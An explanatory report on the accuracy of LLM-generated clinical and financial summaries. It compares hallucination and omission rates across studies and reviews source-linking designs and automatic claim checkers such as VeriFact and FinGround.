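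Staff in an outpatient trial reported more varied hallucinations. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* found that 47% of those who answered a survey had seen them, including false drug allergies, blood pressures, living arrangements and smoking status. One doctor complained that the tool "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". A doctor who saw one hallucination counts the same towards the 47% as one who saw them every day, so the figure doesn't measure how many notes contained them. Only a fifth of those who had seen hallucinations called them frequent.

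### The evaluation of Epic's summaries in seven hospitals

In August 2026 Bodanki and colleagues released a preprint evaluating IP Insights, a summary tool in Epic's health record, across a seven-hospital system. According to Yesil Science's summary of the results, *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters and used, on average, 5.8% of the available notes.

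That percentage may sound worse than it is, because many hospital notes repeat one another or record routine care, and a good summary might need only a few. But the percentage doesn't show whether the tool chose the right notes. To find out, someone would have to search the unused notes for facts that belonged in the summary, and Yesil Science reports no count of such facts.

Clinical Trials Arena describes an older study in which a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one summary. At that pace, checking 706 summaries by hand would take more than 1,000 hours. Bodanki and colleagues instead built an automatic detector that splits each summary into claims and judges them one by one. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five others, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 claims. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims, or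 about seven of the 60 claims in an average summary. For comparison, Shah and colleagues estimated 2.3 hallucinations and inaccuracies per summary for Stanford's ChatEHR.

Five summaries are a very small sample. The detector's labels matched the physicians' on 286 of the 295 claims and differed on nine. If exactly nine of the claims were wrong, a detector that never flagged anything would also have matched the physicians on 286. High agreement is therefore compatible with a recall of zero, and the published summary of the results does not give the detector's recall.

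The nine disagreements allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. If the detector disagrees with physicians on 3% of all claims, the true error rate is about 9% if every disagreement is a false alarm and about 15% if every disagreement is a missed error. Chance widens the range to about 6% to 17%, assuming the 295 claims are independent. The real uncertainty is larger because one misread note can produce several wrong claims in the same summary. The evaluation gives hospitals good reason to check these summaries, but it does not establish an error rate as precise as 11.79%.

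It is also unclear what the detector counted, because Yesil Science describes nearly one in eight clinical facts as "fabricated" without defining a hallucination. Under a broad definition, the flagged claims could include errors that are not fabrications, such as a real test with the wrong date or a diagnosis stated too firmly. Some flagged claims could be correct, if the support was in a part of the record that the detector did not search.

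The consistency results do not depend on the detector's error rate in the same way. The researchers compared 385 pairs, each made up of a summary and a regenerated version. The wording was identical in 32.7% of pairs, and the meaning was the same in 37.9%. When the wording changed, the meaning changed too in about 92% of cases. The measure may be strict enough to count a trivial extra detail as a difference. Even so, two doctors who open the same chart may get different accounts of the patient without knowing it. Yet 45.9% of the clinicians surveyed felt comfortable relying on the summaries with little verification.

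### How often an error occurs and how much harm it could do

In a total error count, a wrong date for a childhood operation counts as much as a missing penicillin allergy. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, proposed a way to separate the frequency of errors from their severity. All of them worked for Tortus AI, a company whose product drafts clinical notes. In each of 18 experiments, GPT-4 wrote notes from 25 transcripts of primary-care consultations. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Doctors marked an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

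| | Errors | Out of | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 12,999 note sentences | 1.47% | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 49,590 transcript sentences | 3.45% | 286 (17%) |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was much more likely than an omission to be major. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A hospital that concentrated on hallucinations would therefore leave most of the major errors in place.

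The framework then uses a method from medical device certification. Reviewers rate how likely an error is, from very low (under 1%) to very high (over 90%). They also rate the possible harm, from inconvenience or a slight injury to one patient up to the death or permanent disability of several. A grid combines the two ratings into a risk level. A tool that regularly omits a patient's occupation can therefore receive a lower risk level than one that occasionally reverses an instruction about medicines. The harm ratings are judgements about what could happen, since no patient received care based on these notes.

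Of the hallucinations, 43% were fabrications, 30% were negations, in which the note contradicted something relevant in the transcript, 17% mixed unrelated topics together, and 10% were invented causes. Negations worried the researchers most. They appeared mainly in the plan, which colleagues read to learn what to do next, and a colleague cannot tell whether the note is right without the conversation.

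One revised set of instructions asked for important negative findings and allowed the model to write "unknown" when the transcript lacked the information. Major omissions in the 25 notes fell from 24 to 10, and major hallucinations fell from four to one. When the model instead extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list, major hallucinations rose from four to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, perhaps because the list lost context such as who stated a fact and whether the doctor agreed. The researchers compared versions on the same 25 transcripts, so the best results may partly reflect instructions that happen to suit those consultations.

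The Stanford pilot, which *JAMA Network Open* published in May 2026, examined how serious such errors were in daily work. Its tool, MedAgentBrief, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft summaries of hospital stays overnight and emailed them to the 11 physicians on one ward. The pilot covered 384 discharges between August and October 2025. In detailed feedback on 100 summaries, physicians reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in two. They judged that 88 could do no harm even without editing, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. According to TechTarget, two independent investigators reviewed that one and concluded that it posed no risk.

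These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate the tool's performance. Physicians used its text for 57% of discharges, and 88 of the 100 summaries with feedback came from that group. We know much less about the drafts they rejected or ignored. MedAgentBrief also checked its own drafts for hallucinations and linked statements to their source notes before anyone saw them, so the 2% is what remained after checking. Such checks cannot recover a laboratory result that the tool never received.

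### Why the published rates differ so much

| Evaluation | Model or tool | Unit counted | Who judged | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven hospitals, from Yesil Science | Epic IP Insights | Claims | Automatic detector | 11.79% flagged |
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 | Sentences | Doctors with the transcript | 1.47% |
| Kornblith and colleagues | GPT-4 | Whole summaries | Reviewers with the original note | 42% |
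| Stanford pilot, from epocrates | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whole summaries | Physicians on the ward | 2% |
| Mehri and colleagues | GPT-4o | Whole summaries | Clinicians without the record | None noticed |

Counting hallucinations per sentence instead of per note can by itself produce a much lower rate, so a supplier can truthfully advertise a small number while a critic truthfully quotes a large one. The notes that Asgari and colleagues studied had 29 sentences on average. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, about 35% of notes will contain at least one. That is not far from the 42% of summaries in San Francisco, which came from the same family of models.

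Definitions differ too. Asgari and colleagues count a statement that contradicts the source as a hallucination, while the Stanford physicians could mark it as an inaccuracy. The San Diego study puts the change from severe to moderate stenosis under "hallucination or erroneous information", but in Shah and colleagues' scheme it would be an inaccuracy. In San Francisco, the researchers had removed identifying details from the notes before the models read them, which left blanks. Kornblith and colleagues list 15 hallucinations in which a model filled one of these blanks with a word such as "headache". A complete record would not have these blanks.

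The tasks also differed in difficulty. A transcript of one consultation is short and complete, and everything in it happened on the same day. A hospital stay produces notes by many authors who revise one another's conclusions. Models have changed too. The San Francisco and San Diego studies used versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI first released in 2023, so their rates are weak evidence of how a tool that a hospital might buy now would perform.

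Who judges the summaries may matter most. The Dutch clinicians reported no hallucinated or clinically implausible content in 292 summaries, but they did not have the patients' records. They could notice a statement that made no medical sense or clashed with the physician's version, but they could not recognise a plausible invention. The result therefore doesn't contradict the Epic evaluation, which used similar software but tested something different.

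### Compared with summaries that doctors write

Doctors make mistakes in summaries too. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. In their own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. The study of simulated primary-care records found 11 inaccuracies in AI summaries and 12 in clinicians' summaries.

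Reviewers can label a statement in a doctor's summary a "hallucination" when the doctor knew it but never recorded it in the notes. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared the two kinds of summary for 100 hospital stays. The 22 physicians who reviewed them found no difference in overall quality. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports that the model's summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies, while hallucinations were equally likely in both. The researchers suggest that some physicians may have included information that was not in the notes. The label can therefore cover true statements by doctors as well as false ones by a model, which has no such knowledge of the patient.

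The Dutch study paired each of 292 AI summaries with a physician's summary for the same patient. Two clinicians rated each pair without knowing which was which. Both versions had a median total score of 14 out of 15, and Mehri and colleagues conclude that quality was comparable. But the total adds marks for completeness, correctness and conciseness, so marks gained for being short can offset marks lost for a missing fact. The AI summaries averaged 124 words against 204 for the physicians'. They scored higher on conciseness and lower on completeness, with no significant difference in correctness.

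The gap between the AI and physicians' summaries was larger in the clinicians' trust than in their scores. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI ones. They both rejected nine AI summaries and none by a physician. Twenty AI summaries scored two or less out of five for completeness, and nine of those lacked the plan for the patient's care. That plan may be the main reason the family doctor who takes over after discharge reads the summary.

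A larger London study, also in *JAMA Network Open*, favoured the AI. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that physicians assessed 649 summaries by clinicians and 645 by GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, against the full records from five hospital sites. They were 22.2 percentage points more likely to accept an AI draft with minor or no edits than a clinician's summary. For missing or incorrect information, 26.2% of the AI drafts scored three or higher for potential harm, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries. For follow-up plans and requested actions, the shares were 26.8% and 51.5%. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Künstliche Intelligenz erstellt teilweise bessere Entlassungsberichte* (2026) more cautiously describes the AI reports as better in part.

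The London reviewers had the full record, so they could see what a doctor had left out. This is a strong advantage over the Dutch design. Clinicians had written their summaries during ordinary work, while the AI drafts came from instructions that clinicians had helped design for this purpose. The comparison is fair if a hospital wants to know whether drafts would improve on current practice, but it does not show that the model is better than a doctor with enough time. The admissions dated from 2022 and 2023, half of the patients stayed three days or less, and nobody used the drafts in live care.

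The London result looks like an improvement when compared with the clinicians' figures. Without them it would have looked alarming, because about one AI draft in four had a notable potential for harm. The 11.79% from the seven hospitals has no such comparison. If the same detector flagged 10% of the claims in physicians' summaries, most of the apparent problem could lie in the detector or in normal medical writing. If it flagged 2%, the tool would be adding many errors.

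For some uses, an AI summary should be compared with a doctor's own quick read of the notes, because a doctor preparing for an appointment would rarely have a colleague's careful summary instead. Kahl and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 million patient encounters in which clinicians spent just over five minutes reviewing a chart. To learn whether the tool helps, a hospital would need to give some doctors the summary and others the same five minutes with the notes, then compare what each group missed.

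## Linking each statement to its source

A clinician with five minutes to review a chart cannot search it again for every statement in a summary. Source links shorten the search by letting the clinician click on a statement such as "potassium 3.5" to open the laboratory entry. The strength of this evidence depends on how the tool made the link.

### Three ways to make a link

In the weakest design, the model writes an answer and then names a source for it. It generates the citation the same way as the rest of the text, so the citation can point to the wrong page or one that doesn't exist. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, tested how well three older models identify their evidence. They gave each model a document, a question and the answer, and asked which sentences the answer came from. They then asked the question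 again with only those sentences. The answer stayed the same in 74% of cases for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash.

A stronger design has the retrieval software add the citations instead of the model. The software cites the passages it gave the model, which guarantees that they exist and that the model received them. But the reader may get ten pages in support of one number, and attaching less text risks leaving out the relevant part. When Lin and colleagues kept only the tenth of each document that software ranked as most relevant, the answer stayed the same 63% of the time on average. When they kept only the top hundredth, it stayed the same 16% of the time.

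Some tools link each summary sentence to a specific sentence in the source by matching them after the model has written the summary. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes one such tool. When a clinician clicks a summary sentence, it opens the patient's note at the most similar sentence. It classes the summary sentence as verified if the similarity score is at least 0.70. But "severe aortic stenosis" and "moderate aortic stenosis" are very similar phrases, so a high score does not show that the note supports the summary.

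In the strongest design, the model writes a placeholder that names a table cell or record entry wherever a value should go, and ordinary software copies the value in.

### How SymGen fills in a sentence

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, built a placeholder system called SymGen at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Suppose the analyst gives it the manufacturer's figures:

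| £ million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 400 | 440 |
| Operating profit | 48 | 44 |

Each cell has a name, such as profit_2024. The instructions tell the model to write that name in braces instead of the value, so it produces:

> Operating profit fell from £{profit_2024} million in 2024 to £{profit_2025} million in 2025.

The software then replaces each name with the contents of the cell:

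> Operating profit fell from £48 million in 2024 to £44 million in 2025.

The screen highlights both figures, and users can hover over either one to see which cell it came from. The model can also put a simple calculation in the braces, such as profit divided by revenue, and the software computes the result.

Exact copying protects only the two numbers, because the model wrote "fell", "million" and the years itself. If the model writes {revenue_2024} where it needs {profit_2024}, the sentence will show £400 million, the revenue, instead of the profit. MIT's *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* (2024) warns that the person checking may not notice a reference to the wrong cell. The model can also type a number without a placeholder, but the screen doesn't highlight that number, so the user knows to check it.

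The researchers inspected the placeholders in summaries of 20 basketball games and found that 99.8% of GPT-3.5's and 99.5% of GPT-4's pointed to the right cell. When they instead searched the finished text for each value in the table and linked every match, only 35% of the links were right for GPT-3.5 and 46% for GPT-4. Basketball tables repeat many small numbers, as tables of laboratory results do, so recording each link while writing is much safer than reconstructing it later.

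On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5 gave 30 acceptable answers in ordinary text but only 21 with SymGen's placeholders, while GPT-4 dropped from 30 to 28. Newer models probably handle placeholders better. SymGen also needed its data in a table or similar structure, which suits income statements and laboratory results but not a doctor's free-text notes.

In the team's user study, presented in 2024, sixty people each checked four basketball summaries against the statistics, two with links and two without. The researchers had introduced each error by replacing one placeholder with another whose value differed by at most two. Every wrong number was therefore copied correctly from the wrong cell, which is the error that SymGen cannot prevent. Links cut the average checking time from 2.50 minutes to 1.98, or about 20%, but people found errors equally often with or without them, even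 though hovering over a linked number would have revealed the mistake.

### What a link can establish

A link from the sentence about operating profit could establish four things, each harder to show than the one before:

- **The source exists.** The link opens the manufacturer's 2025 annual report.
- **It contains the value.** The number 44 is on the page.
- **It supports the statement.** The 44 is this company's operating profit for 2025 in millions of pounds, and the figure for 2024 was higher.
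- **The model relied on it.** With a different figure in the report, the model would have given a different answer.

Recent models are good at quoting real text, but the quotes often don't fully support the models' claims. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about four clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to support every claim with an exact quote. Software checked whether the quotes were genuine, and an LLM validated against human judgement decided whether they supported the claims.

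| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims fully supported by their quotes | Fully supported after a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's claims had at least partial support, so its 37.1% does not mean that most were false. For example, a quote might confirm that a guideline recommends a drug, but not the dose that the claim also gives. The last column shows the results after the researchers searched the guideline sections the model had read, looking for quotes that covered the whole claim. They found most of the missing evidence there, but a clinician who opened the original link would have had to find it themselves.

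Higher-quality sources do not necessarily support a model's statements more fully. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* put the same questions to ChatGPT in 2024 and 2026. The share of high-quality sources rose between the two years, but the share of sources that fully supported ChatGPT's statements rose less, and that rise was not statistically significant.

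### Real quotes with the wrong unit or period

In finance, an answer can be wrong even when its supporting quote is genuine and contains the number given. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, tested ten models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Each had to find figures in companies' SEC filings and give the page and an exact quote. Software accepted an answer if the quote was on that page and contained the number. Depending on the model and settings, between 1.6% and 16.7% of answers passed these checks with a wrong value.

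Of these errors in the basic test, 57% had the wrong unit or scale, such as thousands instead of millions. Another 30% came from the right line but the wrong column or period. One question was about Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the nine months to September 2025. The model quoted a real line with four figures: −1,496, 636, −2,874 and 3,145. It answered −2,874, but the answer key has 3,145. The quoted line has no column headings, so a reader can't tell from the quote alone which figure is right. Nandula suggests that tools also quote the column heading and the statement of units.

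When the software told a model which check it had failed and let it try again, the number of wrong answers that passed did not fall for any model and rose significantly for four. A model could pass by keeping its wrong number and citing a real line that contained it. Letting models reason at length before answering significantly reduced these errors for four of the five ranked models that had this option. Larger models may make fewer of these errors, but the check would still miss any they made.

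A correct answer can also cite the wrong evidence. *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined 192 calculations that GPT-4.1 mini made from company reports. In 27 of them, the result was right but the cited figures did not have the meaning the question required, though independent human confirmation of these labels is incomplete. One table in the study compares Intel's share performance with a technology index that stands at 191 in both 2010 and 2011. A calculation for 2010 that cites the 2011 cell still gives the right result, so the error is easy to miss. A tool that confuses the two columns will be wrong when their values differ.

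### Did the model use the source it cites?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model is meant to answer from retrieved passages. It may instead produce an answer from its training and then look for a passage that supports it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that learned the capital of Germany in training and cites a document that names Berlin. The citation is correct even though the answer did not come from that document.

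*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) uses a planting test to detect citations that a model chose by matching words. The model answers a question from five passages and cites one for each sentence. The researchers then copy a few words from one of its sentences into a passage it did not cite, change nothing else, and run the model again. If the citation moves to the altered passage, the model was matching words, and its citation was not good evidence of where the answer came from.

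Lin and colleagues' software searches for a small set of sentences that produces the same answer from the model as the whole document. This guarantees that the cited text is enough to produce the answer, but not that the model needed it. If the model already knows the answer to a question about Berlin, almost any sentence would pass. The test is more informative for a patient's potassium level, which a model cannot have learned in training.

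A doctor can confirm that level by reading the laboratory entry, whether or not the model relied on it. Someone debugging the model needs to know whether it did, because correcting a document that the model cited but did not use will not correct the next answer.

### Do links make checking faster or more accurate?

Studies since 2024 have found mixed results from linking statements to sources, partly because many people never open the links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, adding sources reduced the share of people who agreed with it from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised the average time people took from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes. It also made people more confident in their final answers, even though the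 AI was wrong.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% if they didn't. Those who opened one may just have been more careful. They were still wrong nearly two-thirds of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

Other displays also affect trust. In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the facts behind an answer made checking about 15 seconds faster but also made people more likely to accept the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 5,151 people, in which labels about sources or confidence changed people's views of an answer only slightly. The effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. In accompanying interviews, people valued sources but found them laborious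 to check.

Showing the source passage beside a statement removes some of the work of checking it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that only 10% to 28% of people clicked external links in earlier studies. In its own study, participants could read the evidence next to each claim, and they judged the AI's output successfully with every type of explanation.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of showing people the filters and calculations behind a chatbot's statements about website visits. In one experiment, every statement was correct, and seeing these steps raised the average accuracy rating from 0.93 to 2.55 on a scale from −3 to 3. In another, four of the ten statements were wrong, and people who saw the steps rated those four as less accurate than other participants did. However, the display marked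 the wrong statements and the conflicting evidence in red, so this experiment shows that people heed a warning but doesn't show whether they can find an error without one.

The evidence from clinicians is thinner, and neither of two studies shows that links help them catch errors. In Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues' *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025), eight physicians answered questions about patients with heart failure. They took 9.45 minutes per patient with the record and a referenced summary, compared with 10.30 minutes with the record alone. Their accuracy was 86.7% with the summary and 88.1% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the study did not test the summaries without references, so it cannot isolate the effect of the links. The 46 clinicians who tried the tool that Parambath and colleagues describe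 rated its usability highly, at 86 out of 100, but that study did not measure speed or accuracy.

### Showing what the tool left out

Links cannot reveal omissions, because a missing penicillin allergy leaves nothing to click. A list of what the tool read and did not read can reveal some of them. For the woman with kidney disease, it might say:

> **Read:** 14 clinic notes and 31 laboratory results, January to December 2025.
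> **Not read:** two radiology reports, six scanned letters, all records from other hospitals.

A doctor about to act on a suspected clot in the lung can now see that the scan report still needs reading. Ordinary software can produce the list from its retrieval log, so the model cannot misreport it. The names and dates are more useful than a total, such as the 5.8% of notes that the Epic tool used, because they show a doctor which documents to open. However, the software cannot list a document it has no record of, and the model may overlook a fact in a document it read.

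Other displays are designed to show facts that the model read but left out. *CARE* (2026) flags sentences in a medical source that seem important but are missing from the summary. In a preliminary study with three clinicians, their own highlights covered 52% of the flagged sentences. The rest could be false alarms or omissions that the clinicians missed. *EvidenceLens* (2026) uses a grid to compare the claims in a financial answer with the evidence. It proposes a user study but does not report one.

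People may not fix the gaps in a model's text even when they can see them. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a display of unsupported claims and omitted facts with 26 researchers who were editing LLM-written text about scientific papers. The researchers trusted the model less than when they had ordinary citations, but they changed its text about as much. Some found the extra information cluttered, and they had limited time.

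### What a usable link records

Nandula's errors show that a page and a quote are not enough. *FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark for financial search tools, sets a more demanding standard. For each reference answer, experts record the exact location of the evidence, the reporting period, unit, currency and data version, and which parts of the company the figure covers. The same idea applies to patient records:

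| Detail | Finance | Hospital | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Company, and which divisions the figure includes | Patient's name and record number | Another company's or patient's data |
| Document version | Original or restated report | Original or amended note | An outdated value |
| Exact location | Page, table, row and column heading | Sentence in the note, or laboratory entry | A number from the next column |
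| Date | Period the figure covers | When staff took the blood sample | A real value from the wrong time |
| Unit | Millions of pounds | Millimoles per litre | A value 1,000 times too large |

The physicians in Verma and colleagues' study also wanted to know who had written each note, because that would help them judge its accuracy.

The document version and the list of divisions would show the analyst that the tool had mixed the manufacturer's original and restated figures. In a hospital, a doctor's colleague may amend a note after the tool has summarised it. The link should then open the version that the model read and warn the doctor that a newer one exists.

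## Checking each claim against the record

A reader who follows a source link must still decide whether the passage supports the statement. An automatic claim checker does this check for the reader. Many checkers also search the record, so they can find evidence that the summary didn't cite.

### How a claim check works

A typical check has four steps:

1. **Split.** A model breaks the output into claims, each of which can be true or false on its own.
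2. **Retrieve.** Software searches the record for the entries most relevant to each claim.
3. **Judge.** A model compares the claim with those entries and labels it supported, contradicted or not addressed.
4. **Combine.** Software turns the verdicts into flags beside the text, an overall score or a decision to reject the draft.

Suppose a summary for the 71-year-old woman with kidney disease contains this sentence: "On 12 March her doctor reduced her ramipril to 2.5 mg a day because of dizziness." The record shows that on 12 March the doctor cut her ramipril, a blood pressure medicine, from 10 mg to 5 mg, without giving a reason. It also lists bisoprolol, a heart medicine, at 2.5 mg a day.

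| Claim | Evidence in the record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Her doctor reduced her ramipril on 12 March | Ramipril cut from 10 mg to 5 mg on 12 March | Supported |
| The new dose of ramipril was 2.5 mg a day | The new dose was 5 mg | Contradicted |
| Her doctor reduced her ramipril because of dizziness | No entry gives a reason | Not addressed |

The check catches the wrong dose because the second claim still includes the drug's name. A careless split might produce "she takes ramipril", "she takes 2.5 mg of a medicine each day" and "her doctor changed a dose on 12 March". The record supports all three, since she takes 2.5 mg of bisoprolol each day, so the check would miss the error.

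Splitting can also create false claims that the summary never made. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary that listed several tests, including CT scans and a heart ultrasound, followed by three conditions the tests had not found. The model paired the tests and conditions wrongly and produced the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which a heart ultrasound cannot show.

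The judging step needs exact rules. The instructions in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) treat certainty as part of the claim. If a doctor wrote "?PE" for a suspected clot in the lung, the claim that the patient has a clot counts as contradicted. They also forbid the model from accepting a claim just because it sounds medically plausible.

Claims that something is absent need an extra search, because a record rarely lists every symptom a patient does not have. *VERGE* (2026) describes a system that searches clinical notes for symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer. Before accepting that a symptom is absent, the system searches the note for any wording that could indicate it, then checks whether that wording applies to this patient now.

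An overall score can hide a failed check on an important claim. If the record supports 29 of 30 claims, the summary scores 97%, even if the unsupported claim is the ramipril dose. A clinician therefore needs to see which claims were flagged. Some systems also correct the text. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes one that rewrites each false claim and checks it again, for up to three rounds.

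### VeriFact and the clinicians' labels

VeriFact splits the summary into claims and the patient's record into short facts. For each claim, it retrieves up to 50 facts, along with the type of note, the kind of author and the date. Llama 3.1 70B, a general model that anyone can download, then gives a verdict and a reason. In one example, a summary stated that doctors had put a patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact labelled this "not supported" because the nursing notes showed that the tube was for a procedure.

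The test data came from 100 patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Each patient had two accounts of the hospital stay, one written by a doctor and one written by Llama from the notes. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the dataset, contains 13,070 propositions from these accounts. The researchers split each account once into sentences and once into smaller claims, so the total covers the same text twice.

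Three clinicians labelled each proposition as supported, not supported or not addressed by the patient's other notes. "Not supported" included propositions that the notes contradicted or only partly supported. The majority verdict became the reference label. When all three disagreed, two more clinicians labelled the proposition, and if those two also disagreed, a third joined them to settle it by discussion. According to the 2025 preprint, the first round took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label.

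| Text from the LLM's accounts | VeriFact's agreement with the reference labels | Clinicians' agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Smaller claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure of 93.2% from the final paper and says VeriFact outperformed the clinicians' 88.5%. The comparison favours VeriFact because, in the preprint, its best result came from checking sentences, while the clinicians' figure came from smaller claims. VeriFact's figure is also the best of many settings the researchers tried on the same data.

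More importantly, agreeing with a majority verdict is easier than agreeing with one fallible colleague. If two clinicians each label 94% of claims correctly and make independent mistakes, they will agree about 88% to 89% of the time. The clinicians' 88.5% agreement on smaller claims is therefore compatible with an individual accuracy of about 94%, well above VeriFact's 88.8%. For sentences, the same method gives an individual accuracy of about 92%, close to VeriFact's result. VeriFact may match a typical clinician on sentences, but these figures do not show that it is better.

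VeriFact did worse on the accounts that doctors wrote. Even with "not supported" and "not addressed" merged into one label, it agreed with the clinicians about 79% of the time. The doctors knew things from the bedside and from other wards that were not in the available notes, and VeriFact often labelled statements based on that knowledge "not supported" when the clinicians had chosen "not addressed". A hospital may see the same drop once doctors start adding their own knowledge to a draft.

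The reference labels are also least certain for the claims that matter most, those the record may not support. When at least one clinician had labelled a claim from the LLM's accounts "not supported", the clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. Selecting claims this way guarantees some disagreement, but the figure still shows how hard it is to establish that a record does not support a claim.

Retrieval had the largest effect on VeriFact's performance. Agreement rose as the number of retrieved facts increased from five to 50, and had not levelled off when the researchers reached the limit of their hardware. VeriFact treats the record as true, so it can approve a claim based on an old error that a later note corrected.

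Duke University's health system used a modified version of VeriFact, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, to check a record-search tool called Scout. Gao, Balu and colleagues, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, manually reviewed all 187 claims in Scout's answers about five patients. All 170 claims that the checker labelled as supported were correct. The record also supported 11 of the 17 claims that the checker flagged. In some of these false alarms, the checker missed evidence that Scout had cited correctly, and in others it treated a fair paraphrase as an error.

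The checker flagged 17 claims, of which only six were unsupported, a precision of 35%. It wrongly flagged just 6% of the supported claims, but unsupported claims were so rare that the false flags outnumbered the correct ones. Two of the six unsupported claims were factually correct but lacked a suitable citation. The checker missed no unsupported claims in this sample, but six are far too few to establish its recall.

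### FinGround and near misses

Financial claims need different tests depending on what they assert. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, sort them into six types, shown here with examples from the invented manufacturer:

| Type | Example | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Revenue was £440 million in 2025 | Match the value, unit, period and company to a table cell |
| Temporal | The factory closed in 2025 | Compare the dates |
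| Attribute | Jane Smith is the finance director | Match the person to the role |
| Comparative | Revenue grew by 10% | Recalculate the change |
| Regulatory | The rules require this disclosure | Look up the rule |
| Computational | Operating margin was 10% | Find the formula and inputs, then recalculate |

Removing the sorting step roughly doubled the share of unsupported claims left in FinGround's answers. The need for sorting was greatest for computational claims, 28.4% of which were wrong in the researchers' test set, compared with 8.3% of regulatory claims.

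The test set was 1,200 answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, both old models, with claim-by-claim labels from three financial experts. FinGround's recall was 90.2% and its precision 92.7%. The paper also reports 8.6% false negatives (errors that the checker missed) and 6.1% false positives, but does not define what these are percentages of. A recall of 90.2% would mean that the checker missed 9.8% of errors rather than 8.6%.

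Of the missed errors, 38% were reworded numbers close to the true value. Another 29% needed several pieces of evidence, but the search had found only some of them, and 19% depended on a time period that the text did not state. Cautious wording such as "approximately" or "may" caused 52% of the false alarms. Restated figures caused 31%, because the evidence contained both the original and the revised value.

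Guo and colleagues then tested 50 claims whose false values were within 5% of the true ones, and recall fell to 71.4%. With so few claims, true recall could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60% to just over 80%, but a drop would be expected given the causes of the missed errors. The misses were concentrated among differences of 0.3 percentage points or less and amounts of money within 2% of the truth.

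Such errors matter most to a financial user because they look plausible. An analyst who knows the manufacturer will notice revenue of £440 billion, but probably not £420 million in place of £440 million. Yet that 4.5% error halves the growth since 2024, from 10% to 5%, because growth is a small difference between two large numbers. Small errors can also reverse a decision that depends on a limit. If a loan agreement requires debt to stay below three times annual earnings, reporting a ratio of 3.05 as 2.95 makes a company that has broken the agreement appear to comply.

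A stricter numerical tolerance caught 89% of the near misses but raised the false positive rate by 8.3 percentage points. Where small errors have serious consequences, Guo and colleagues recommend that a person check every number. Rules that compare and recalculate figures exactly can do some of this checking.

FinGround can also rewrite the claims it rejects, but 4.1% of the rewritten claims contained a new error. In one case, it changed the reported improvement in operating margin from 3.2 percentage points to 1.2. The correct figure was 1.1, so the remaining error was smaller but less obvious.

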